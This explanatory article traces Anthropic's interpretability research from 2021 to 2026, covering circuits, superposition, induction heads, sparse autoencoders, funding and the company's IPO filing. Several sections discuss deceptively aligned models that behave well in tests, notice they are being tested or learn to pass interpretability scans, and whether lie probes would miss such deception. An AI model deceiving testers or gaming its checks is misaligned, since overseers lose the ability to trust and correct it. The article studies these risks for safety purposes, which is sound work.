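# Anthropic's mechanistic interpretability programme as a multi-year bet, 2021 to 2026

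## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what did Anthropic commit to in 2021?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that produce it. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude language models, has paid a team to do this research since it was founded in 2021. For years the work was not part of any product, and nobody knew whether it could succeed on a model large enough to be useful.

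Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the computation that turns a model's input into its output. Much other interpretability research has a more modest aim. A saliency map, for instance, marks the parts of a picture that counted most towards a classifier's answer, but does not explain how the classifier got from the picture to that answer.

### Why nobody can simply read the weights

A programmer who wants to know why an ordinary program did something can read its source code, which people wrote and a compiler turned into the binary that the machine runs. A neural network's parameters are the equivalent of the binary, but no one wrote source code for them, as Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, explained in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Developers choose an objective and an architecture, and an automatic training procedure then adjusts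 the parameters until the network scores well on the objective. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, borrowed Olah's description of such systems as grown more than built in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

The developers of a neural network can see every number in it, so "black box" is a slightly misleading name. They can record what each unit does on any input, see every connection and its strength, and repeat the same experiment on the same network as often as they like. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. But the developers don't know what the numbers mean. A weight (the strength of one connection) fixes how strongly one unit acts on another, and it is uninformative until somebody knows what both units stand for. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that researchers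 who studied vision networks often published pictures of the weights in the first layer, where the inputs are the red, green and blue channels of an image, but almost never did so for deeper layers, where the inputs are the outputs of other units that nobody has identified.

### A car detector, and what happens to it

The units are neurons. A neuron computes one number by multiplying each number it receives from earlier neurons by a weight, adding up the results and, in many networks, replacing a negative total with zero. The numbers that a network's neurons compute for a particular input are called activations. Weights stay fixed after training, but activations change with every input.

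The standard small example comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found a neuron in one of its middle layers with a high activation whenever the picture contained a car. They followed its connections back a layer and found strong positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of the neuron's field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part. With invented numbers, the computation looks something like this:

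car = max(0, windows above + wheels below − 1.5)

In this simplified example, each input is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. A car has both wheels and windows, so the neuron outputs 0.5. A bicycle has wheels but no windows, so its total is −0.5 and the neuron outputs zero. The neuron also outputs zero for a house, which has windows but no wheels. The real network uses graded values and a small grid of weights for relative positions, but its logic is similar, and the researchers read that logic from the weights.

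A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that stands for a recognisable concept, such as "wheel", "window" or "car". In the simplest case the direction is a single neuron, but in general it is a weighted mixture of many. The wheel, window and car features, with the weights between them, form a circuit, which is a group of connected features that together carry out a step of computation. Olah compares neurons to the variables in a program and weights to its instructions. Someone who knows what the variables hold can start to follow the program.

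Researchers can easily fool themselves about what a neuron detects. Olah's group therefore looked at which photographs activated a neuron most, and also generated images from scratch, adjusting them step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Everything in a generated image is there because it made the neuron respond, which gives some evidence of cause as well as correlation. For one family of neurons that detect curves, they assembled seven separate lines of evidence. For the most demanding, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of it, and checked that it behaved much like the original. They argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when its weights are edited.

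In the layer after the car detector, however, InceptionV1 has no pure car neuron. The network spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah's group called this superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Later layers can still recover whether a car or a dog was present, as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture. A network could fit the extra features because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly so.

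Using one neuron for several concepts lets a network get by with fewer neurons, but it makes the network much harder to understand. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron that responds to five concepts connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them relates 25 pairs of concepts, and no one can consider those relations separately.

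Language models seem to be much worse in this respect. In his talk, Olah suggested that this is because they have a far wider range of rare things to represent. Edges occur in almost every photograph, while his own name might appear once in a hundred million tokens (words or pieces of words) or less. A model can overlap rare features with little interference because they seldom occur together. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers first looked inside language models, they found some readable neurons, but the vast majority were a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. A later technique, the sparse autoencoder, recovered many cleaner features from the jumble. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and other researchers have challenged it.

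### From vision models to a company

By 2021 Olah had worked on interpretability for about seven years, on and off. He spent four years at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, and had several false starts. A topological approach worked only on trivial networks, and he made little progress in compressing a network's internal representations into something easier to view. He settled on working out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect, an approach he called "almost stupidly simple". He then led the interpretability team at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues wrote *Zoom In*, and left in December 2020.

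In one of the last projects of that period, the team examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, and found neurons far more abstract than those in InceptionV1. One responded to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the word "lemon". About 5% of the model's final layer had to do with geography, which Olah said he would never have guessed. He argued from this that researchers should start from the neurons, because if they search only for what they expect, they will miss the rest. He also told 80,000 Hours that the work would have been impossible without access to a state-of-the-art model, and estimated that outsiders studied large models one to three years late. If so, this research is best done inside an organisation that trains such models.

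Anthropic was to be that organisation. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, formerly its vice-president of safety and policy, had started the company with at least nine other OpenAI employees. According to Dario Amodei, the founders decided to make mechanistic interpretability central to the company's direction and to focus it on language models.

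That is a chief executive's recollection four years later, in an essay urging more investment in the field, but documents from 2021 support it. In its first funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) listed tools to make large models more interpretable among its research aims, along with reliability and the use of human feedback. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic AI safety research startup* (2021) quoted the company's goal as "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems". Olah was also already using the word "bet" in 2021, when he told the interviewer that one distinctive part of Anthropic's research agenda was "a big bet on interpretability".

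The move to language added another risk, because language models are transformers, an architecture whose attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another and have no real counterpart in the vision networks that Olah knew. He had only recently switched to language models and called himself an amateur in the area. He and his colleagues had already reverse engineered a couple of simple circuits, which had seemed "quite easy", and he saw no fundamental reason why the approach should fail. But he thought it reasonable for others to stay sceptical until somebody had shown that it worked.

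The team's public record begins in December 2021 with the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where Anthropic publishes its interpretability work. There the team asks whether people can reverse engineer transformer language models into computer programs that humans understand, and says only that it will try. The first items, none of which could have been sold, were a mathematical framework demonstrated on toy models, some exercises, recordings of rough informal talks and a few notes on software tools.

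### What was at stake

When Olah gave the interview, Anthropic had 17 people and no office, and it was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a computing cluster for all its research. Neither the interview nor the funding announcement includes a figure for interpretability alone, so how much Anthropic spent on it is unknown. But one of the founders was working on it, and the company had advertised for a data visualisation specialist who would mainly support that work.

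It was quite uncertain whether the money would produce results. Olah said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. He had reasons to think this gap could be bridged. Features often seemed to become crisper as models improved. Some circuits were full of repeated patterns, and in the curve detectors this symmetry had cut the work by a factor of 50. There might also be larger structures, comparable to tissues in the body, that would show researchers where to look closely. Failing that, society could assign a thousand people to audit an important model. Olah liked the fallback of automating the analysis with AI less, because it would make one immature method depend on another.

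Olah said that "relatively optimistic" might mean odds above 50%, and added that he was probably "slightly delusionally optimistic". He wanted other groups to pursue other approaches so that nobody had to rely on this one. Some colleagues gave it no chance, and a researcher he respected had once told him that all interpretability research was bullshit.

Any benefit was also well in the future. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether interpretability had ever made a system work better or more reliably. Olah could point to concerns it had revealed. For example, CLIP had a neuron for almost every trait that American law protects against discrimination, including pregnancy and disability. He knew of no compelling case in which such a finding had led to a fix. He partly welcomed this, because research that did not improve models would not speed up the race to build them. But it also meant that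 the work could not recoup its cost through better models. No product depended on it either, so it would continue only if the people in charge of Anthropic kept believing in it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may put the mission in its charter ahead of shareholder value. It could therefore turn down profit for research, but it still had to raise money. In May 2021 it raised its first $124 million from a group led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long been concerned about AI safety, and said publicly that it expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term". Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, which raised $580 million. In announcing that round, Anthropic cited its progress in reverse engineering small language models, so interpretability was by then part of what it presented to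 investors. In 2021 Olah had a general hope that, as models became capable enough to be useful, lack of trust in them would be the next obstacle, and a company that was good at making them trustworthy could earn money from that. From 2023 Anthropic sold Claude, so it also had to consider customers and release dates.

### What would have counted as success

Olah described several degrees of success to 80,000 Hours, from most to least ambitious. In the best case, researchers understand everything that goes on inside a transformative AI system (one powerful enough to reshape society) and can be confident that it is not lying to them or manipulating them. He also hoped that people might learn from such a system and become wiser. Failing that, researchers might understand part of the model, enough to tell whether it is being manipulative at a given moment. If they can't do that either, they might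 still catch some problems with some probability, and get the chance to start again instead of releasing a flawed system. At the least, problems caught in weaker models could give society a sense of how common such faults are before stronger models arrive.

Wiblin objected that finding 80% of the problems would do little to reassure anyone who expects AI to improve so fast that a single missed error is catastrophic. Olah replied that he still aspired to catch all of them, and was describing how the work could help in progressively worse scenarios. He thought concrete examples of unsafe behaviour, even in weak systems, would also be valuable, because it is very hard to get people to coordinate around an abstract danger.

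In the later talk, Olah defined the top of the range more exactly as being able to say that a model will never, in any situation, deliberately do some harmful thing X. His best guess at how to establish this was to show that the model contains no features that could take part in deliberately doing X. That requires a complete list of the features, because a rare feature missing from the list might be the one that matters. He therefore thought the field's usefulness for safety would largely depend on superposition. He called the goal "wild and kind of crazy" and a North Star, and did not claim to be anywhere near it.

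The most ambitious of these outcomes, a full account of a frontier model, would be an unprecedented scientific achievement, while the most modest would arguably require catching only a single fault before release. Olah attached no dates to any of them and did not say how many problems would have to be caught, or how reliably, so the bet could fall far short of its original ambition without failing.

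## What reasons has Anthropic given for funding it?

Anthropic's reasons for funding interpretability grew more urgent as its models improved. In 2023 the company defended the work as a risky bet that would matter most if AI proved hard to make safe. By 2025 Amodei was describing a race between interpretability and advances in the models, with a company goal for 2027, and he had added some commercial reasons. Anthropic wrote nearly all of this to persuade outsiders, so it is better evidence of how the company justified the spending than of what determined the budget.

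### A bet on the harder scenarios

In March 2023, Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety*, an account of its research strategy. The company said it did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and it sketched three possibilities.

In the optimistic scenario, existing training techniques already do most of what is needed to make advanced AI safe. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than its makers, so nobody should build one.

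Anthropic could not tell which of the three scenarios it was in, so it chose a portfolio of research that would be of some use in each. If the optimists were right, interpretability would do little more than confirm that models are safe. At the easier end of the intermediate range, the company expected to make a lot of progress by refining its training methods. At the harder end, where simpler methods would fail, it wrote that interpretability "seems like our best bet". If safety turned out to be unattainable, better ways of measuring how unsafe a model is would help to convince everyone else to stop.

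Anthropic also had a more specific argument, about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in tests only to deceive its testers. If all of the company's other safety research succeeded, it would have a model that passed very hard tests, including "honeypots" designed to tempt a model to misbehave. A well-intentioned model would pass them, but so would a sufficiently clever deceiver, and Anthropic would be unable to tell one of the best outcomes from one of the worst. The company judged that telling them apart was nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

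Anthropic called the project "a big, risky bet". It hoped to audit a model much as programmers review code, and either find unsafe parts or give strong guarantees that there were none. It saw signs that this was feasible in the circuits found in vision networks, in similar results in small language models, and in a mechanism that seemed to explain much of a model's ability to learn from the text in its prompt. It also committed to changing direction if other work looked more promising.

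Olah had argued in 2021 that this research needs inside access to the largest models. By then, his argument had become part of Anthropic's case for its own existence. The company added that many serious safety problems might appear only in such models, so it had to build them to study them. It acknowledged that research motivated by safety might speed up the release of dangerous systems.

The software designer Andy Matuschak found this unpersuasive. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, he could see no discussion of the incentives of the founders, funders or staff, all of whom would face strong pressure to go faster. His complaint is fair, and it applies to interpretability because a company under pressure to ship has an obvious reason to cut research that doesn't improve its product. The essay contains little about what would prevent that.

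### Foundations before applications

Two months later, Olah explained in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) why the team was studying such small pieces of networks. The team had concentrated on superposition, and he conceded that its longer-term path to analysing whole models had "often been obscure".

Olah thought that a company worried about deception would fall into a trap by looking for it directly. A network contains so much computation correlated with any plausible guess that a researcher who looks for support will usually find some, even if the guess is wrong. Claims about small circuits are narrow, but researchers can check them. He compared them to the axioms of mathematics and to a computer's assembly instructions. Mathematicians and programmers seldom work at that level, but they can go back to it when they need to settle whether something is true. On this argument, funding research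 on circuits gives researchers a way to check the more useful claims that come later.

Olah also tried to answer the objection that no team could ever study millions of features one by one. Features often come in families, so someone who sees the pattern doesn't need to examine every member. In some language models, for instance, his team had found neurons that each seemed to respond to a particular word in a particular language. Similar features also recur in different networks. This affects the value of the research as an investment, because if features recur, work on one model partly carries over to the next. If they don't, he and his colleagues had written in *Zoom In*, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that they stop changing every year.

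Olah now accepted that automating the analysis, the fallback he had liked less in 2021, could be the best way to keep pace with AI. He was still reluctant, partly as a matter of taste, and likened it to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no person can follow. He also worried that using AI to audit AI might fail in the same circumstances as other safety measures. Two years later Amodei counted AI labelling of features among the field's advances, without repeating Olah's reservations.

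Olah's last reason had little to do with safety. He believed that neural networks contain something beautiful and that this would justify the research even if the dangers were less pressing. He added that researchers in a field this young learn more by following their own tastes than by working backwards from safety goals. Few companies would publicly give such a reason for employing people, and it assumes there is time to explore.

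### A race with the models

Amodei no longer assumed this in April 2025. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. But he also wrote that AI as a whole was further ahead and moving very fast, and he asked researchers, competitors and governments to help interpretability get ahead of it.

Amodei's central analogy was an MRI scan. He wanted a checkup that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems in a finished model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) could exploit. Developers would alternate scans with training, as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. He thought such tests would probably become a key part of how Anthropic decided whether to release its most capable models.

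In a footnote, Amodei added that a scan is useful only if it stays independent of training, like the test examples that developers hold back to measure what a model has learned. He recommended against training a model directly on scan results, because the model may learn to pass the scan even if its problems remain. He also recommended that developers limit how often they use the results to adjust their training methods, because each use leaks a little information about the test and makes later scans of that model less reliable.

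Several of his other reasons are absent from the 2023 essays:

- **Misuse.** Developers can discover a jailbreak only by stumbling on it or searching for it. If they could see inside a model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.
- **Science.** Models predict DNA and protein sequences well, but the patterns they use are often hard for biologists to understand. Interpretability could turn some of those predictions into biological insight.
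- **Welfare.** If people came to think that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, they could not rely on the systems' own reports, because training might have taught a model to pretend to be fine.

Amodei also thought the research could change politics. He doubted that companies would slow down for safety, given how much money AI could earn, but thought truly compelling evidence of danger might just barely make it possible. He considered interpretability the most likely source of such a "smoking gun". Anthropic's 2023 plan for the pessimistic scenario had also relied on the hope of convincing others.

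He acknowledged that knowing a model's features and circuits does not by itself reduce any of these risks. His main evidence that it could help was an exercise in which one group of researchers planted a flaw in a model and other groups tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

### The forecast and the goal

Amodei predicted that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He would "bet strongly" on this if progress continued on its current path. His goal was for Anthropic to reach, by 2027, the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

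The goal has an earlier date than the forecast partly because it is less ambitious. It covers most problems rather than all of them, and Amodei did not specify that it had to hold for very advanced models. A company can also set a target that it has only a moderate chance of meeting, whereas a forecast that someone would bet on strongly should be more likely than not to come true.

Amodei may have chosen 2027 based more on when interpretability would be needed than on how fast he expected it to progress. In the same essay he wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for AI with the abilities of a whole population of brilliant people, could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, though he did not say that this was why he chose the date. If both of his forecasts came true, the full scan would arrive roughly three to nine years after the systems for which it was most needed.

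To narrow that gap, he proposed export controls on advanced chips. He thought they could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that democracies could use part of that lead to get interpretability ready. That lead is too short to close a three-year gap, so his plan depends on a partial scan being useful, which is roughly what the 2027 goal describes.

It is unclear how anyone could tell whether Anthropic had met the goal. Amodei did not define "reliably", "most" or "model problems". Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so nobody can work out what share a tool has caught. Researchers can plant flaws and count how many the tool finds, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose naturally. At the end of 2027, Anthropic and a critic could disagree about whether the same results met the goal.

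### Commercial reasons

In its 2023 account, Anthropic divided its safety research into two kinds. It called the development of better training methods "alignment capabilities" and noted that this work is often economically valuable. It classed interpretability as "alignment science", which checks whether those methods work, and made no similar claim about its economic value.

By 2025 Amodei did see a market for interpretability. Some customers avoid AI in high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can put firm limits on its errors. Mortgage lenders also face a legal obstacle, because they must be able to explain their decisions. Anthropic would therefore try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explanations.

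The mortgage example is reasonable, because a chatbot can already write a plausible reason for refusing a loan, and interpretability might show whether that reason affected the refusal. But a lender can avoid the problem by using a simple statistical model that it can explain in full, so it's uncertain how much lenders would pay for interpretability.

Amodei mentioned the commercial advantage while urging other AI companies to spend more on interpretability, and he told competitors who disliked the prospect to invest too. If they had all done so, the advantage would have shrunk. He may well have believed in the commercial opportunity, but he was using it to get rivals to do more research.

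Recruitment is a more plausible benefit in the short run. Amodei told readers that it was an ideal time to join the field, appealed especially to neuroscientists, and advertised openings on Anthropic's team. Olah's remarks on beauty and personal taste would appeal to the same people. A well-known research group can help a company compete for scarce researchers even if the group sells nothing. But neither man gave recruitment as a reason for the funding, so this is an inference.

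Amodei wrote that Anthropic was also investing in interpretability startups. One was Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools for use outside Anthropic. The stake could make money, but that money would come from Goodfire's customers, so it would not show that Anthropic's own team had paid for itself. Amodei's wish for more people to work on interpretability explains the investment at least as well as a financial motive does.

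All this only slightly weakens the claim that the research had no product payoff. In 2025, four years after the spending began, Amodei still described the commercial use of interpretability as something in the future. The prospect of revenue may have made it easier for Anthropic to keep funding the research, but it can't explain why Anthropic started.

### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and had to explain itself to investors who would want a return. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) put its revenue for the first half of the year at $16.28 billion.

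Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the offering, states the company's mission on its cover as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company must weigh this mission alongside its stockholders' financial interests, but the mission does not oblige the directors to fund interpretability in particular. A special share will give the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so new shareholders alone could not outvote them.

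Reuters had seen a draft of the prospectus before the public filing. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic described safety work in the draft as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and as one of several things its limited funds had to cover, along with computing power and expensive staff. The draft gave no figure for safety spending. Earlier that month, Anthropic had disclosed that about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. That share covers all safety work, and presumably only part of it went to interpretability.

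Anthropic was not short of money. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, although it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Even a few hundred researchers' salaries would be small compared with these sums. Interpretability probably has to compete hardest for computing power, because the same chips can train the next model or serve customers.

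thezvi also thought that Anthropic was playing down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to bear real costs for safety, so as to look more like a normal company. If he is right, the filing may understate how much the founders care about research of this kind, just as the earlier essays had reason to overstate it. The 2023 case for working at the frontier did survive the change of audience. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reported that Anthropic still argued that it must make AI more powerful in order to make it safer.

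These documents cannot establish the founders' motives. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes a public exchange with a critic in 2026 in which Amodei pointed out that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the company's costly safety decisions. The best evidence against a purely commercial motive for funding interpretability is that Anthropic began paying for it years before the company had anything to sell.

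### Does the threat of deception justify this method?

Anthropic has relied most on the argument that a deceptive model will behave well in tests, so people have to look inside it. Amodei compared behavioural testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You may learn something from the answer, but it is unwise to rely on it.

The premise has become stronger since 2023. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that a model's possible awareness of being tested was a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess safety. Reading a model's written reasoning is another easy way to check a model, but Lindsey (2026) warned in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of a model's thinking now does not appear in that text. He gave this as one reason for the team's turn towards nearer-term safety work.

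This is a good argument for looking inside a model. But reverse engineering is only one way of doing so, and a much cheaper one is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one concept in a model's activations. To build a basic probe for lying, researchers record the activations while the model lies and while it tells the truth, average each set, and subtract one average from the other:

direction = average when lying − average when honest

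They then multiply each number in a new activation by the matching number in this direction and add up the results. A high total suggests a lie. For example, a model with two neurons might have activations that average (0.8, 0.4) when it lies and (0.2, 0.5) when it is honest. The direction is the difference between them, (0.6, −0.1). A typical lie scores 0.44 and a typical honest answer 0.07, so a new activation of (0.7, 0.5), which scores 0.37, looks like a lie. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls linear probes "the dumbest possible technique". The procedure needs only two sets of examples and some arithmetic.

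A probe also gives much of the independence that Amodei wanted from his scan, because training does not directly reward the model for evading the probe unless developers train against it. So this part of his case does not favour the expensive method.

Olah had identified the weakness of probes in 2023, using the example of a vision network with a layer that detects dog heads. The layer before it has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that earlier layer will indicate a dog detector there, because those features together predict a dog very well, but the layer may have nothing that represents a dog's head. A lie probe could similarly respond to talk of secrets, or to the style of a story about a con man, and still score well on every example the researchers collected.

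This matters most for models that learn to deceive by themselves, which is the case that worries Anthropic. Researchers can train a probe only on lies they already know about, and Amodei noted in 2025 that the clearest experimental examples of deception came from models whose training researchers had steered in somewhat artificial ways. A model that learned to deceive without such steering might look different inside. The probe would then miss the deception, and nobody would have a reason to doubt the result.

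A full account of the model's features and circuits would in principle solve this, because researchers could see what the probe was measuring. Producing such an account is expensive, and Astral Codex Ten recounts that by 2024 and 2025, researchers who tried to use maps of features for practical tasks such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. Different teams also produced different maps of the same model, and features with neat names turned out to respond to much vaguer things.

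The maps were also incomplete. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Anthropic would then have found at most about 3% of them. Such gaps are tolerable if the aim is to catch some lies, but not if it is Olah's North Star of showing that a model will never deliberately deceive. That is the one thing reverse engineering might make possible that a probe cannot. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, soon replied to Amodei's essay that interpretability was unlikely to become that reliable.

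The threat of deception therefore justifies spending a good deal on methods that look inside models. Some of that money should go to the slow work on features and circuits, because researchers need that work to tell when a probe is wrong. But the threat alone does not justify making a complete map the main aim. Anthropic also had to believe it could finish the map in time, and in 2025 it had little evidence for that.

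## What did the research achieve between 2021 and 2025?

In December 2021 Anthropic's interpretability team could explain toy language models with one or two layers. By March 2025 it could trace some of the steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, took to reach an answer. For most of that period, the results had no evident use outside research. But each one removed an obstacle that might have ended the project, which gave Anthropic a reason to continue, even though another obstacle usually followed.

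Anthropic says on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that it would previously have submitted its interpretability articles to the online journal Distill, which was on hiatus. The record is therefore largely the team's own account, though outsiders replicated some of the results.

### Models small enough to read

A transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers, which consist of ordinary neurons and process each position separately. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream, a running total at each position, and adds its output to that total.

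In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied models with at most two layers of attention and no MLP layers, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, had 96 layers and used both kinds. They showed that each attention head does two separable jobs. Some of its weights determine which earlier token it takes information from, and others determine how that information changes the prediction of the next token. By multiplying out these weights, they turned a one-layer model into tables of three-token patterns such as "keep … in mind". A single table could have 2.5 billion entries, too many for a person to take in, but the model's algorithm was now understood.

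The tables also explained a mistake. If *a* is the earlier token, *b* the current one and *c* a possible next one, a head's effect has roughly this form:

effect(a, b, c) = attention from b to a × boost that a gives to c

To raise the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", an attention head must have "in" and "at" both attend to "keep", and "keep" must boost both "mind" and "bay". The same head must then also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The bug was trivial, but the researchers had used a model's weights to explain why it failed.

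In two-layer models, the researchers found something more like an algorithm. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace, and "Ada" appears again later. A previous-token head in the first layer copies the identity of each token to the position after it, so the position of "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came just before. An induction head in the second layer matches the new "Ada" to that record and copies "Lovelace", making it more likely as the next token. This worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the model could not rely on which words usually go together.

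Eleven weeks later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the prediction error on the 50th token of a passage minus the error on the 500th. They followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same period in which induction heads formed.

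To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, the researchers removed them from small attention-only models. Nearly all the in-context learning disappeared. They also changed the architecture so that a one-layer model could form the equivalent of an induction head, and the model then showed the jump in in-context learning that one-layer models had lacked.

Anthropic's researchers did not test the effect of removing attention heads in their largest models, where the evidence was mainly correlational. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they did find heads that copied random sequences and also did more abstract work, including one that matched words across English, French and German. Olah's bet on small circuits needed this kind of result, in which a mechanism from a toy model turned up again in a model thousands of times more complicated.

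"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" did not improve any product, and it covered only part of a transformer. Elhage and colleagues reported "much less success" with MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They thought the clearest way forward required neurons that people could interpret individually, but they had found few.

### Five features in two dimensions

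The suspected culprit was superposition, which until then was mostly a conjecture. Six months after the work on induction heads, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested it in tiny networks for which they had invented the features themselves and so knew the right answer. Each network had to squeeze a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then recover the original:

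h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and multiplying h by it measures how far h points in each of those directions. The bias b is a constant added to each result, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on important features.

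The researchers gave one network five features and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

A worked example shows how the network can recover five numbers from two. Suppose each direction has a length of about 1.2 and the bias is −0.45. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, multiplying by Wᵀ gives 1.45 for feature 1, 0.45 for its two neighbours on the pentagon and −1.17 for the two features on the far side. Adding the bias changes these to 1, 0 and −1.62, and ReLU turns the −1.62 into 0, so the network recovers the original list exactly.

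When features 1 and 3 are both active, they largely cancel because they point in nearly opposite directions. Their outputs fall below zero and are set to zero. Only feature 2, which lies between them, appears in the output, with a value of 0.45, even though it was inactive in the input. The researchers called this kind of error interference.

Whether such errors are tolerable depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs. If each is active on half of inputs, this rises to 81%, and storing five features in two dimensions would be useless.

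The experiments also showed that small networks can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. With 40 neurons, a network learned to approximate the absolute values of more features than it could have handled without overlap. Elhage and colleagues had shown that superposition can happen and explained when it is useful, but they thought it "very unclear" how much of this carried over to real networks.

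This work did not help anyone build a better chatbot, but it gave the team three approaches to try next. They could build models without superposition, look for the overlapping directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two.

### A year with a dead end in it

The team had already tried to make neurons easier to understand by changing the model. In June 2022 it published Softmax Linear Units, which replaced the function that each neuron applies to its total input. This made more neurons understandable, but it seems to have made others harder to understand. Researchers then trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

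Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, explained why with a small calculation. It uses a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts perfectly there and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss (the prediction error that training minimises) is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The neuron that responds to two kinds of text gives the lower loss, so training will produce it. The researchers concluded that this approach could not work for language models, even as a research tool.

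Nearly 13 months passed between *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, the longest gap between milestones. The team had little output to show for that period. Anthropic listed a study of how toy models memorise their training data, an investigation of an oddity in the residual stream that the team provisionally attributed to a common training algorithm, and some informal essays and updates.

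### How a sparse autoencoder works

What finally worked was to leave the model alone and train a second network on its activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, which researchers call a dictionary. Call the activations of one layer at one token x. The encoder works out how strongly each feature in the dictionary is present:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

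Here Wₑ holds the encoder's weights, and b_d and bₑ are biases. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations. It multiplies each feature's direction, d, by that feature's strength and adds everything up:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts all the weights, biases and directions to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a huge number of tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

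The left term is the reconstruction error, and the right term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The researchers use λ to set the weight of this penalty. Raising it shortens the descriptions but leaves more out, though at low values the descriptions are accurate but have too many features to read.

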